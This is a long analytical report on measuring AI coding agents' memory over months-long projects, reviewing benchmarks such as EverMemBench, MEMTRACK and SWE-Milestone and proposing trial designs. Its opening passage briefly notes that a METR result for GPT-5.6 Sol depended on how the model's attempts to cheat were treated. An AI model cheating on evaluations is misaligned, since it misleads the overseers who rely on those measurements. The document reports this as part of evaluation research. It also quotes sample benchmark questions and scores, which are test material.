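Since May 2026, METR has warned that time horizons above about sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By comparison, five engineers working full time for four months put in about 3,200 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version of the suite take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). With so few long tasks, the estimates also depend on how METR analyses the results. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily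 on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

It is also difficult to measure how long people take to do the tasks. METR pays skilled contractors to do most of its tasks, but for some it has no reliable completion time and relies on experts' estimates or the time a quality check took. Long tasks are the most expensive to time.

Even with a thousand month-long tasks, the measure would miss most of what the clinic team cares about. METR makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to both agents and contractors, so an agent can have a long horizon without having to remember what someone said in week 2. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code.

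METR has since extended the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. They also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The longer tasks address the shortage of long tasks, but a task can take many hours without giving an agent a team's history to remember.

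The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, and attributes the overestimate to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks a program can mark. iXBT reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But these tasks differ from METR's in many ways besides the context they need, so we can't tell from the gap in results how much of the agents' difficulty comes from memory.

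### Eight months with one agent

The closest thing to a full trial so far is one developer's record of his own project. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of work on a research program with Claude Code, from January to August 2026. By the end, the codebase had 633,446 lines in 1,936 files. Helwig treats the period as one continuous collaboration, although the agent's context was compacted or restarted many times. The last two months alone had 90 session boundaries.

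Helwig began with conventions, such as an index of memories that the agent had to read first after every compaction. He added a searchable memory store in May. From July, he logged every run of the hooks, the small programs that save and retrieve memories. They ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, and all but one of the failures came in the first three weeks. These numbers show that the memory system was running, but not that it made the agent work better.

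For ten days in August, Helwig also logged what the system showed its reader. Of 68 prompts, 14 involved building, investigating or deciding something, and only those could trigger a reminder about past work. The system gave three reminders. Helwig judged all of them relevant, but two responded to automatic messages that nobody was going to read. That leaves one useful reminder in ten rather quiet days, and he says he can't tell whether it prevented any repeated work.

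Helwig's most telling evidence is from early in the project, before he had these tools. In three consecutive sessions, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed in the code but wasn't in use. The relevant design documents were in its context each time, so this was a case of having information and not using it, one of the four failures described earlier. The proposals stopped after he introduced two measures: an inventory that the agent must consult before proposing anything new, and automatic warnings not to rebuild what exists. He doesn't credit either one, because he introduced them together while the project was changing anyway. He also didn't count the sessions in which the agent could have made the same mistake but didn't, so nobody can calculate how frequently it made the mistake when it had the chance.

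The record also shows that a fault in the harness can look like forgetting. A backup model for searching the store produced vectors (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the wrong length, so its searches always failed, but the system still spent time on it whenever the main model failed. In the worst case, the system found the right reminders but took 8.1 seconds, which was over the 3-second limit, so the agent never saw them. The software's 580 offline tests did not catch the delays. A tester who wasn't checking the memory system's health during a trial would have blamed the agent for the missing reminders.

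Helwig acknowledges that he studied one project with one person and one agent, and had no comparison period without the system. He also notes that models and tools improved over the eight months, he learned as he went, and he and the agent he was assessing produced the record together. He didn't measure how much work the upkeep took. *Codified Context* (2026), a record of 283 coding sessions over 70 days, gives some idea of the effort. The developer used 4.3% of substantive prompts to build and maintain the files that held the project's knowledge.

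### An experiment with a rule for losing

To find out whether the reminders prevent anything, Helwig registered an ablation on 30 August 2026, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. For 14 days, the system will still record when each reminder is due but won't show it. Helwig will then compare this period with the 14 days before it.

He counts an incident when a hidden reminder names an existing subsystem and the agent then builds something that overlaps with it in that session. He and the agent score the overlap separately and report any disagreement. The results would support the system if there were two or more incidents without reminders and fewer with them, at a similar volume of work. No incidents despite at least five hidden reminders would count against it. Any other result would be inconclusive. A second experiment, also lasting 14 days, would switch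 off the automatic check of the memory system at the start of every session and measure how much longer faults go unrepaired.

The rule is specific, and few developers say in advance what would prove their tool useless, but the test is weak. Two incidents without reminders and one with them would count as support, yet if reminders made no difference, three incidents would still split at least that favourably to the system half the time. In a fortnight as quiet as the ten days in August, only about four reminders would come due, so the system couldn't fail the test. The two scorers don't see each other's scores, but both know when the reminders are off. The plan would be much stronger with several randomly chosen periods and an outside scorer. No results appear to have been published as of November 2026.

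### Two other records

Zhang and Song (2026), in *Written by AI, Managed by AI*, cover a shorter and busier project, with 391 sessions in about a month. Zhang directed two AI roles that rebuilt roughly 80,000 lines of an app, and wrote none of the code himself. (AI wrote the paper too, as the authors disclose.)

They describe a problem very close to the clinic problem. One file held both settled decisions and the discussions that led to them. When the agent reloaded it in later sessions, it couldn't tell conclusions from rejected options, and put abandoned schemes into new designs. The remedy was to split the file in two. A short file now holds only the current state and is overwritten after each task, while a log keeps the history, including rejected alternatives and the reasons. For new work, the agent loads the log only if it needs to trace a decision.

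Zhang's corrections then fell from 0.79 per session (45 in 57 recorded sessions) to 0.53 (20 in 38). If the underlying rate hadn't changed and corrections were independent, a difference that large would occur about one time in six. The drop in one serious kind of error, from nine cases to none, is harder to attribute to chance. But Zhang ran the project, designed the remedy and judged the result, and the authors can't rule out that corrections fell because he and the agent had learned to work together. They reply that an earlier attempt, which only shortened the rules, hadn't helped.

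A developer may also make fewer corrections because he is checking less. After the change, Zhang's messages shrank to things like "Continue", which the authors take as a sign of success. The developer in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a twelve-week case study, deliberately read almost none of his agent's code, so a log of his corrections would look excellent no matter how much the agent forgot.

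*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) is the longest record, covering 25 months of an in-house AI system at WhatsApp, from 2023 to 2025. The system produced more than 3,000 accepted code changes, and about 20% of the engineers used it weekly by the end. The 2025 version carries memory from one session to the next. The researchers say this helps it stay consistent on features that take several weeks, but they don't measure the effect. Accepted changes rose sharply in 2025, but WhatsApp had also rolled the tool out to everyone and given it new ways to plan and search, so memory may not explain the increase.

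The two small records describe how memory fails, and the large one shows that a company can use an agent for years without finding out whether the agent remembers anything. Following an agent for a long time doesn't help much on its own. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) follows one for almost four months, about the length of a full trial, but has no baseline to compare it with.

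### When colleagues do the remembering

A good team hides an agent's failures by fixing them. If the backend lead sees the agent's nightly copy of the calendars in review and has it removed, the app works and the project counts as a success. After a few such incidents, she'll start adding "don't copy the calendars" to her tickets, and the agent's results will improve even though its memory hasn't.

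At WhatsApp, the reported success rate depended heavily on how edited changes were counted. In one clean-up, the system generated 632 changes to replace an unsafe piece of code. Engineers accepted 252 as they were, took over and edited another 312, mostly in minor ways, and abandoned 68. The success rate is 40% if only untouched changes count and 89% if edited ones count too. Mao and colleagues also give a rate of 83%, which excludes edited changes from the calculation. Who reviewed the changes also made a difference. This clean-up had a dedicated team of reviewers and achieved the 83% rate. Another type of fix, reviewed by code owners across the company, achieved 31%, partly because people ignored the changes until they lapsed.

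For a memory trial, it makes sense to score the agent's first submission, before anyone has helped. Colleagues can agree to leave reminders out of the tickets used as probes, and can correct the agent as usual afterwards. The tester should report the reminders next to the scores. Otherwise an agent with no memory may seem nearly as good as one with a good memory, because its colleagues work harder to compensate.

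People, tools and models also change during the trial. Developers learn what to write down for an agent, and a security officer who always caught the same mistake may leave in week 11. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) studied one long collaboration between a person and an AI system, and the system changed during the study. Such changes can be large. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October, though OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they handed over. A team that had introduced a memory system between those months could have reported that it doubled the agent's success.

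Comparing groups of projects that run at the same time solves most of this problem, provided that agents are assigned to projects at random. A new model or a change in working habits then affects both groups about equally.

A team with only one project can randomly choose when the agent may use its memory. Sixteen weeks contain eight fortnights, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them to have memory on. If memory made no difference, the probability that those four would be the four best is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The memory system must keep saving information during the other four, as Helwig's will, or the memory will have gaps when the agent can use it again. Some effects will still carry over, since a nightly copy built in a fortnight without memory stays in the code until somebody removes it.

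## Questioning the agent about a recorded project

A company that has finished a project already has the months of history that a full trial would need to produce. A tester can replay the team's record to an agent in chronological order, let it choose what to save, and then ask questions such as "Why don't we keep a local copy of the clinics' calendars?" This takes hours instead of months and costs less than any other proxy test. A wrong answer harms nobody, and every agent gets the same history. The agent usually doesn't have to write code, so its programming skill has little effect on the score.

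### Four choices

The tester can use a real record or a generated one. A real record has the half-finished sentences and silent changes of mind that an agent would meet at work. But someone has to read all of it to write a reliable answer key, and the people in it have to agree to let the tester use their messages. If a language model writes the record, the tester knows every decision in advance and can plant new ones. Most of the tests in this section use generated conversations, but *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) starts from real conversations with a group assistant that was already in use.

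How the record reaches the agent also matters. If it arrives one day at a time, the agent has to decide in week 2 whether a ten-minute exchange is worth saving, as it would on the job. If it arrives all at once, the agent can write its notes knowing how the project turned out. And if the agent can still search the original record when it is questioned, it doesn't need to have saved anything.

An agent that expects questions about rejected ideas will save rejected ideas. The tester should therefore keep the topics and number of questions secret. As in a full trial, each question should start from a fresh copy of the memory store.

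Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they include the right answer among the options. If one option reads "Tell the product manager that the team rejected nightly copies in week 2", the agent only has to recognise a decision that it would have to think of by itself at work. Open questions avoid this, but a person or another model has to mark them.

### EverMemBench's simulated year

EverMemBench applies this method to workplace chat. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company whose 170 employees work on five projects for a year. (This is not the Hu whose survey of agent memory appeared earlier.) Each project has about 38 participants, three group chats and roughly 10,000 messages. The paper describes a project as a million tokens long, but its own statistics give an average of 845,111.

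Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the conversations. It began with a plan for each project of more than 400 small tasks with owners and deadlines. The plan also included dependencies between groups, such as a data format that one group defines and another has to use. It then wrote the chat one working day at a time. For each day, it received the tasks that were starting, continuing or ending, summaries of the past week and month, recent instructions from managers, and a description of how each person writes. It also added outside news for people to chat about.

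Each day's chat then had to pass four checks. Simple rules caught messages sent outside working hours or by people who weren't in the group. A language model checked whether tasks began and ended on schedule, whether anyone contradicted earlier events, and whether people wrote in character. A repair program edited the chats that failed, and any that still failed after two repairs went to a person.

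The 2,400 questions are of nine types:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step recall | 213 | What is the link to the finished design, as opposed to the draft? |
| Multi-step recall | 249 | What did the owner of task A work on next? |
| Duration | 300 | How many working days did a task take? |
| Constraint | 402 | Who should make a change to a shared data format? |
| Proactivity | 427 | A customer will sign today for 25% off. Should the assistant draft the contract, although such discounts need approval? |
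| Update | 268 | Which tool applies to a new service after a change of policy? |
| Style | 176 | How would this colleague write a progress report? |
| Skill | 169 | How would this colleague speed up a slow service? |
| Role | 196 | What would a project manager stress after an outage? |

The three recall types are open-ended questions, and the other six are multiple choice with four options. Each memory system receives the chat in daily batches and has to build its store before it sees any question.

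To remove questions that need no memory, Hu and colleagues gave each question to four strong models without the chat and rejected it if most of them answered correctly and confidently. They also checked that the relevant part of the record, and no other part, was enough to answer the question. Human reviewers then checked the doubtful questions and a sample of the rest.

The filter seems to have worked. Without any history, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini got 8% to 12% of the constraint, proactivity and update questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The most sensible-sounding option is usually a trap, like the nightly copy. A tester who used 25% as the baseline would underestimate how much memory contributes.

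### Results, and an error in the abstract

Hu and colleagues either put a project's whole history in the context window or connected the model to one of four memory systems, which select 1,000 to 3,000 tokens for each question. In another condition, they gave the model the evidence for the question. The table shows the percentage of right answers for two of their three models. The memory-system results are for MemOS, which did best of the four on average.

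| Type | GPT-4.1-mini, no history | Whole history | MemOS | Evidence given | Gemini 3 Flash, whole history | MemOS | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step recall | 15.0 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 69.0 | 98.1 |
| Multi-step recall | 2.0 | 2.4 | 18.9 | 98.0 | 26.5 | 10.8 | 88.4 |
| Duration | 12.7 | 7.0 | 15.7 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 20.7 | 54.3 |
| Constraint | 11.7 | 63.4 | 69.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 81.8 | 99.3 |
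| Proactivity | 10.1 | 25.1 | 52.0 | 86.7 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 98.1 |
| Update | 7.8 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 98.5 | 100 | 90.7 | 99.2 |
| Style | 17.6 | 39.2 | 29.0 | – | 67.1 | 38.6 | – |
| Skill | 26.0 | 35.5 | 32.5 | – | 53.3 | 62.7 | – |
| Role | 26.5 | 38.3 | 48.5 | – | 68.9 | 71.4 | – |

In the paper's tables, Gemini 3 Flash answered 26% of multi-step questions correctly when it read the whole history and 88% when it was given the evidence. GPT-4.1-mini scored 98% with the evidence. Only Meta's Llama 4 Scout stayed low, at 37%, often because it declined to answer when the evidence came in fragments. For the other two models, most of the difficulty was in finding the right messages and connecting them, so better search could help a great deal. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 26% as the score when models have the evidence, and anyone who relied on it would conclude that better search can't help.

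On proactivity, GPT-4.1-mini with MemOS achieved 55% of the possible gain over its score without the history, the measure described earlier, but it achieved only 18% on multi-step recall. When it read the whole history instead, it achieved 20% and less than 1%, respectively. The paper doesn't report Gemini 3 Flash's scores without the history, so the same calculation isn't possible for that model. Some of its 88% score on proactivity with MemOS may come from spotting which option sounds like a trap.

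The memory systems helped the weaker models slightly, if at all, and hurt the strong one. MemOS raised GPT-4.1-mini's average over the nine types from 37% to 43%, while every memory system lowered Gemini 3 Flash's 73% average by 13 to 20 points. A strong model apparently loses more from the messages that a search leaves out than it gains from having less to read. But answering all 2,400 questions with the whole history takes about two billion input tokens, compared with at most seven million for the memory systems, plus one pass over the record to fill the store.

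Questions about duration remained hard even with the evidence, perhaps partly because of the answer key. One sample question asks how many days passed between the start of a task on 4 April and its completion on 10 April. The key gives seven and lists "6 days" among typical wrong answers, though many people would say six. Other failures are real mistakes, such as counting a weekend as working days.

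The average also includes three types that have little to do with keeping up with a project. Imitating a colleague's writing style counts for as much as knowing which policy is in force. A team choosing an agent for the clinic project would learn more from the constraint, proactivity and update scores alone.

### Knowing who said it

An agent reading a group chat has to work out whose decision it is reading, which isn't necessary with a single user. The multi-step questions in EverMemBench show how badly agents can do at this.

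One question asks how long the colleague who wrote the documentation for the login service waited after finishing it before starting another task. The question doesn't name the colleague, and several people mention the same documentation tool, so the agent has to work out who wrote it. The agent also has to ignore a message promising to finish "today", which was sent two days before the work was actually done. Then it has to follow the same person through 81 days of other people's conversations to the next task. The message announcing that task says "I'm starting", so a memory system that saves the sentence without its sender loses the information needed to answer.

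The person who writes most is often not the one who decides. In a sample question about a shared data format, the developer who defined it wrote three or four relevant messages, while a colleague who only used it wrote more than thirty. The memory systems tended to name the colleague. A memory system could easily overlook the clinic team's security officer in the same way, since she may write one message a month and still make the final decisions about patients' data.

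The same sentence can also mean different things depending on who writes it. *MemOps* (2026) describes this as a central difficulty of group memory. For example, "Fine, let's store the phone numbers" changes the rule if the security officer writes it, but not if the designer does. An agent that stores only the sentence will record a new rule even when the designer wrote it. Some answers depend on who is asking, such as the answer to "What do I still have to finish this week?" *GroupMemBench* (2026), a larger test of group conversations, includes questions of this kind.

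Models can also attribute decisions to people who never made them. In another EverMemBench question, a developer wants to use a different code library for a new module, although the project had settled on a single library with the project lead's approval. When the search failed to find this decision, 76% of systems chose the answer in which the lead lets developers choose a library for each module. In a real team, that mistake would lead the developer to think the lead had allowed the different library.

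Accuracy fell from 54.5% on questions that needed one chat group to 33.6% with two and 19.7% with three. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that connecting information across groups is the main challenge. However, all the three-group scores are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only eleven such questions, too few for a reliable figure. The comparison also doesn't account for question type, and questions that span groups may be of harder types.

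### Newer models on the same questions

In October 2026, Guo, Tao and colleagues reported EverMemBench results with newer models in *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory*. Their own memory system, T-Mem, scored 79.5% with GPT-5.5 and 77.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. T-Mem finds messages that match the question, searches the surrounding conversation for others from the same episode, and labels each one as an update or a supporting detail.

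These scores give equal weight to every question, whereas Hu and colleagues averaged over the nine question types. Weighted by question, Gemini 3 Flash's older result with the whole history comes to about 76%. The best memory system of October 2026 ran on a much newer model but scored only about three points higher. The memory system did better on the recall questions (64% against 54%) and worse on constraint, proactivity and update (94% against 98%). The comparison is rough because GPT-5.5 marked its own answers to the open questions, and other changes in the marking could easily account for three points.

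With GPT-5.5, plain keyword search scored 67.4%, the memory system A-Mem 64.9%, and search by similarity of meaning 63.3%. *MemOps* reports a similar finding from GroupMemBench, where plain retrieval could match systems that process what they store. Testers should therefore include keyword search as a comparison. If a memory system can't beat it, the extra processing may be discarding information needed to answer the questions.

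Agents can still easily confuse old and new decisions. On GroupMemBench, T-Mem with GPT-5.5 answered only 39% of questions about changed information correctly, its worst result among the six question types. Guo and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same retrieved messages in two forms, once as a chronological list and once with labels showing which messages updated which. With 48 messages, the labels raised accuracy by 7.6 points. The list already contained every date, so the model evidently had trouble working out from dates alone which message replaced which.

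### MEMTRACK's tickets, chats and code

A software team records its decisions in more than one program. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with 47 timelines of events in Slack (chat), Linear (tickets) and Git (code history). The agent uses tools to read messages, open tickets and search files. It then gets questions one at a time, about three per timeline, without knowing how many will follow.

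Deshpande and colleagues built the timelines in three ways. Some start from real problems in open-source projects that a small code change had solved. An agent picked out suitable cases, two people removed those without a clear answer, and another agent invented plausible chat and tickets around them, along with false leads and irrelevant talk. Others start from situations that four experts had met in their own work. A model turned these into events, and the experts corrected them. For the rest, people and a model developed the story together, and a person then tried to solve it to check that it could be solved.

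When a test starts from a solved problem, the tester can mark the agent against a real solution. Starting from the experts' experience probably makes the office life more believable, but the answers then depend on what the experts thought to include.

A model marks the answers for correctness. Two further measures concern how the agent works. Redundancy is the share of tool calls that fetch something the agent has already fetched, and efficiency falls with the number of calls *n* once it exceeds ten:

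efficiency = e^(−(*n* − 10) ÷ 10)

Twenty calls give 0.37. Neither measure means much alone, because an agent that gives up at once has perfect efficiency.

| Agent | Correct | Efficiency | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.1% | 0.67 | 21% |
| GPT-5 with Mem0 | 61.0% | 0.66 | 21% |
| GPT-5 with Zep | 60.1% | 0.66 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.4% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Mem0 | 11.8% | 0.66 | 24% |
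| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Zep | 14.0% | 0.66 | 24% |

GPT-5 was the best model in October 2025, at about 60%. The memory tools Mem0 and Zep made no significant difference. (Another table in the paper gives GPT-5 58.8% with Mem0 and 60.4% with Zep, which doesn't change the picture.)

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that models don't use memory tools effectively. They found, for instance, that an agent opened the same ticket on its 8th and 25th tool calls. But the agent has little reason to use memory tools in this test, because Slack, Linear and Git stay open during the questions and it can look everything up again. A memory store could at most save some rereading. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether Mem0 or Zep would help an agent that had followed the conversation in week 2 and could no longer access it.

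Some questions hardly depend on the conversation. One sample question is how many Python files in a repository import a certain package. The chat contains reasons somebody might care, but an agent that had never seen the chat could count the files from the code. By the rule for probes in an earlier section, this question measures engineering skill.

### Long spans with little in them

MEMTRACK's timelines span about 37 days (878 hours) on average, and the longest spans more than four months (3,049 hours), but they contain little text. The average timeline has only 40 events and about 4,000 tokens, or roughly six pages. No timeline has more than 11,100 tokens, so even the four-month one would fit many times over into the context window of any current model.

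Dividing the size of each record by the time it covers shows how different these tests are.

| Project | Time covered | Record | Tokens per calendar day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic app (estimate) | 16 weeks | 1.3 million tokens | about 12,000 |
| EverMemBench, average project | 1 year | 845,111 tokens | about 2,300 |
| MEMTRACK, average timeline | 37 days | 4,010 tokens | about 110 |

The 38 people on a project in EverMemBench write about 40 messages per working day in total. The clinic team of eight writes 240, by the earlier estimate, and also holds meetings. EverMemBench's simulated year therefore contains about as much history as ten weeks of the clinic team's record, and an average MEMTRACK timeline contains about as much as two hours. MEMTRACK has the calendar time but not the volume of history, which are two of the three lengths that "months-long" can mean.

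A short record can still show whether an agent uses the latest version of a decision. The clinic team's database decision and its two changes, for example, would fit into three messages. But a record that short couldn't show whether the agent would find the latest version among thousands of other messages. It would help if every test reported the time covered, the number of tokens, and how much text separates a decision from the question about it.

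Older tests were less demanding. Conversations in LoCoMo involve only two people and, by the count in *GroupMemBench*, average 9,000 tokens. LongMemEval uses longer histories between one user and an assistant, of 115,000 tokens or more. Dialogues in GroupMemBench average 2.7 million tokens, about twice the length of the clinic team's sixteen-week record.

### Histories of other kinds

A persistent agent accumulates records of its work as well as chat. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests what can be learned from those records. Its 451 questions concern web agents that had used online shops, a forum and a company's service desk. The records cover what the agents saw and did, and include screenshots. They total 25 million tokens in the small version and about 115 million in the larger one.

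The questions cover what pages contain, how they change after an action, how to carry out common tasks, which problems recur, and which assumptions from other websites are false here. Each memory system returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence per question, and the same model uses that evidence to answer for every system. This tests the memory separately from the model that reads it, which a tester might also want to do when comparing two memory stores for the clinic agent.

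Coding agents that searched the history as ordinary files got the best results. OpenAI's Codex scored 69.3% this way, and a version with extra instructions and scripts scored 72.5%. The best of the existing search-based systems scored 48.5%. Codex took about three minutes per question, which is acceptable during a two-day programming task but too slow for a chat.

Even when it was given exactly the right records, a Codex agent in a pilot answered only 52% of questions about recurring problems, compared with 90% of questions overall. Each question about a recurring problem is a message and a screenshot from an inexperienced worker. This is fairly similar to the clinic probe, where the product manager describes what she wants and the agent has to realise that it has been tried before.

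*A Scalable Benchmark for Repository-Oriented Long-Horizon Conversational Context Management* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoCoEval, which simulates one developer who talks to an assistant for 30 to 70 turns about changes to a real repository. Requirements change during the conversation, some statements are misleading, and each conversation reaches 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the end, the assistant answers questions about what the developer said and writes a function, which automatic tests check. The tests measure whether the assistant can use what it was told, and they reduce the need for a model to judge the result.

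Before writing the conversations, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt all 1,825 candidate functions using only code from the repository. They removed the 788 (43%) that it solved, because those functions required no memory of the conversation. LoCoEval has no team, though, and its history is one long conversation instead of months of separate sessions.

*IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) covers building design, where a digital model of the building serves the same role as code in software. Clients' decisions, cost assumptions and corrections come up in conversation but often aren't recorded in the building model. Each of the 143 tasks has 25 to 40 earlier sessions, in which users mention the needed facts while asking about something else. To answer the final question, the agent needs both those facts and a fresh look at the building model.

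The best memory system answered 32.4% of questions correctly when it had to decide for itself what to save. Accuracy stayed below 60% even when the researchers passed on only the messages with lasting facts, or used a stronger model to answer. The researchers separately checked whether the retrieved text was on the right subject, whether it contained the facts needed, and whether the answer used them. The systems often retrieved notes on the right subject that had lost the important details. In the clinic project, an equivalent note would be "Team discussed copying calendars", with no record of what the team decided.

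### Tidier than real talk

Generated conversation makes some things too easy. In EverMemBench, everyone with a task has to talk about it, and the checks require each task to end exactly on its deadline, so no task in the simulated year should finish late or be dropped without mention. The checks also remove contradictions and breaches of managers' instructions. Messages average 41.5 words, and people say explicitly when a task is complete. In the clinic team's chat, by contrast, the discussion of nightly copies might end with just "ok, live queries then".

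Real conversations can also be easier to remember, because people repeat themselves. Hu and colleagues sent for review any questions they found that a second part of the record could answer, so each answer tends to depend on a single part. In a real project, a colleague may mention the double bookings again in week 5, giving an agent that missed the first exchange another chance to learn about them.

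Another concern is that the best model in the original results, Gemini 3 Flash, is related to the model that wrote the conversations. Hu and colleagues argue that the generator chooses only the wording, because their plans fix the facts. But a model might still find it easier to follow wording like its own. Having another company's model write some of the projects would settle this.

The five projects may also be more alike than five real ones. MemOS scored between 40.7% and 43.2% on each, and chance could explain differences that small, but Mem0's scores ranged from 30.0% to 42.5%. A high score on all five is weaker evidence of how an agent would do at a sixth company than you might expect from 2,400 questions.

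A team could check how much the tidiness of generated records matters by writing thirty questions about a few weeks of its own chat and comparing the agent's score with its score on a generated record of the same length. Thirty questions are too few to rank two similar agents, but enough to reveal a drop from 90% to 50%.

### Answering when asked

Even when the record is realistic, being asked a question alerts the agent that there is something to remember. IFCMemoryBench gives the strongest cue, since its final question explicitly invites the agent to consult its memory. Even EverMemBench's proactivity questions include the reminder as one of four options.

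Several of the eight behaviours set out earlier hardly appear in these tests. The agent makes no promises during a replay, so the tests can't check whether it keeps them. It also can't learn from a correction or ask the right person, though it can name that person in an answer. Only tests in which colleagues write back can cover these behaviours. EverMemBench also instructs models to pick one of four options even if they lack the information, so they can't answer "I don't know".

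A bad result is therefore easier to interpret than a good one. An agent that can't say why the team rejected nightly copies when asked directly is unlikely to bring up the reason unasked. But an agent that answers correctly might still not think of the reason on its own in week 14. Replay is useful for eliminating weak memory systems before anyone spends money on a longer test.

The tester can measure part of the remaining gap with the same recording. After the replay, the tester asks the agent for a short plan for a free-appointment search, without mentioning calendars or earlier decisions. The tester then asks why the team rejected nightly copies. An agent that plans a nightly copy but answers the question correctly remembered the decision and didn't connect it with the task. The question has to come after the plan because an agent that hears it first is unlikely to plan a nightly copy.

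## Giving the agent a chain of dependent programming tasks

The second kind of proxy test requires the agent to write code, not just a plan like the one for the free-appointment search. This lets the tester see what the agent builds and how its code affects later work. The tester divides the history of a real repository into successive tasks and gives them to the agent in order. The agent starts each task from the code as it left it after the previous one, so a careless choice in the second task may cause a failure in the seventh.

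Some tests look similar but restore the project's official code before every task. *EvoArena* (2026), for example, assembles its series of milestones from reference versions of the repository, so the agent apparently never has to build on its own mistakes.

### Five linked tasks

Suppose the clinic team gives the agent five linked tasks: the calendar page, bookings, reminders, the waiting list and the free-appointment search. As long as everything before it is sound, the agent passes each task 90% of the time. Its chance of passing all five is

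0.9⁵ = 0.59

About four chains in ten fail even though the agent has forgotten nothing. The success rate drops to 35% with ten tasks and 12% with twenty, so a low score on a long chain is not in itself a sign of poor memory.

To see whether memory plays a part, the tester first measures the pass rate for single tasks in a control run, where a fresh agent gets each task separately, with sound reference code and a full description. Suppose it passes 90% of these tasks, but only 33% of the real five-task chains succeed. That corresponds to about 80% per task, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, which is ten points lower than in the control run. The agent may have forgotten something, or its own code may have flaws that the earlier tests didn't catch.

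A second control can distinguish these causes. Each time the agent has passed every task so far, the tester makes two copies of its code and memory. The agent continues from both copies, but with the second it also receives the earlier decisions that the next task depends on, as in the evidence-given condition. If the pass rate on the second copy returns to 90%, the agent had forgotten those decisions or failed to use them. If it stays at 80%, the code is more likely the cause.

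Distinguishing 59% from 33% takes about 56 chains per condition, according to the formula for full trials. Comparing single tasks on copies of the same code takes fewer resources, and it may be the only option, because the best-documented test of this kind has only seven chains.

### How SWE-Milestone builds its chains

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) replays the development of seven open-source projects. The paper's ICML 2026 page is titled *EvoClaw* and uses both names for the benchmark.

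A single commit is often too small to make a sensible task, and a release can bundle hundreds of changes. Deng and colleagues therefore divide the history into milestones, which are groups of commits that serve one purpose. Their program, DeepCommit, first records which commits change lines that earlier commits added, which functions they touch and which files tend to change together. Claude Opus 4.5 then picks out commits that began something new, groups each with the commits that completed it, and works out which milestones depend on which. It splits milestones that are too large and merges ones that are too small.

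The new order can stop the code from compiling, so DeepCommit has to rebuild the project at every milestone. A change that no longer applies is usually missing a dependency, which DeepCommit adds. It also checks that the code compiles and that the tests can be found. It recovered 87% of the tests that the original changes mentioned. Deng and colleagues ran the tests three times and discarded any whose results varied.

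This produced 98 milestones, between 9 and 23 per project. On average, each changes 570 lines in 27 files. In six of the seven projects, a milestone would take a person an estimated one to three days, so a chain of 13 represents roughly three to eight weeks of work. Some chains cover as much as 750 days of real history, but the agents worked on each chain in a single run, taking between two and nineteen hours per project on average.

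The agent finds its tasks in a queue, where a milestone appears once its prerequisites are done. It marks each finished milestone with a tag, and a copy of the code goes to a separate container for testing. According to the instructions, the agent has full memory of all previous tasks, but this is no longer true once the harness compacts the context, which Claude Code did at about 160,000 tokens.

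### From over 80% to 38%

Deng and colleagues count both the tests that the new work should make pass and the tests that passed before and should still pass.

recall = required tests fixed ÷ required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a milestone requires ten tests and the agent fixes eight but breaks three old ones, its recall is 0.80, its precision 0.75 and its score 0.77. The researchers average the scores within each project and then over the seven projects. They ran 12 models in four harnesses, in 15 combinations. These are some of the results:

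| Harness | Model | Score | Precision | Recall | Fully solved | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% | $76 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% | $88 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 47.6% | 5.9% | $69 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% | $25 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% | $115 |
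| OpenHands | Kimi K2.5 | 20.2% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 8.5% | $4 |

The agents scored over 80% when they got the same milestones one at a time, on the project's official code. The largest drop was on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

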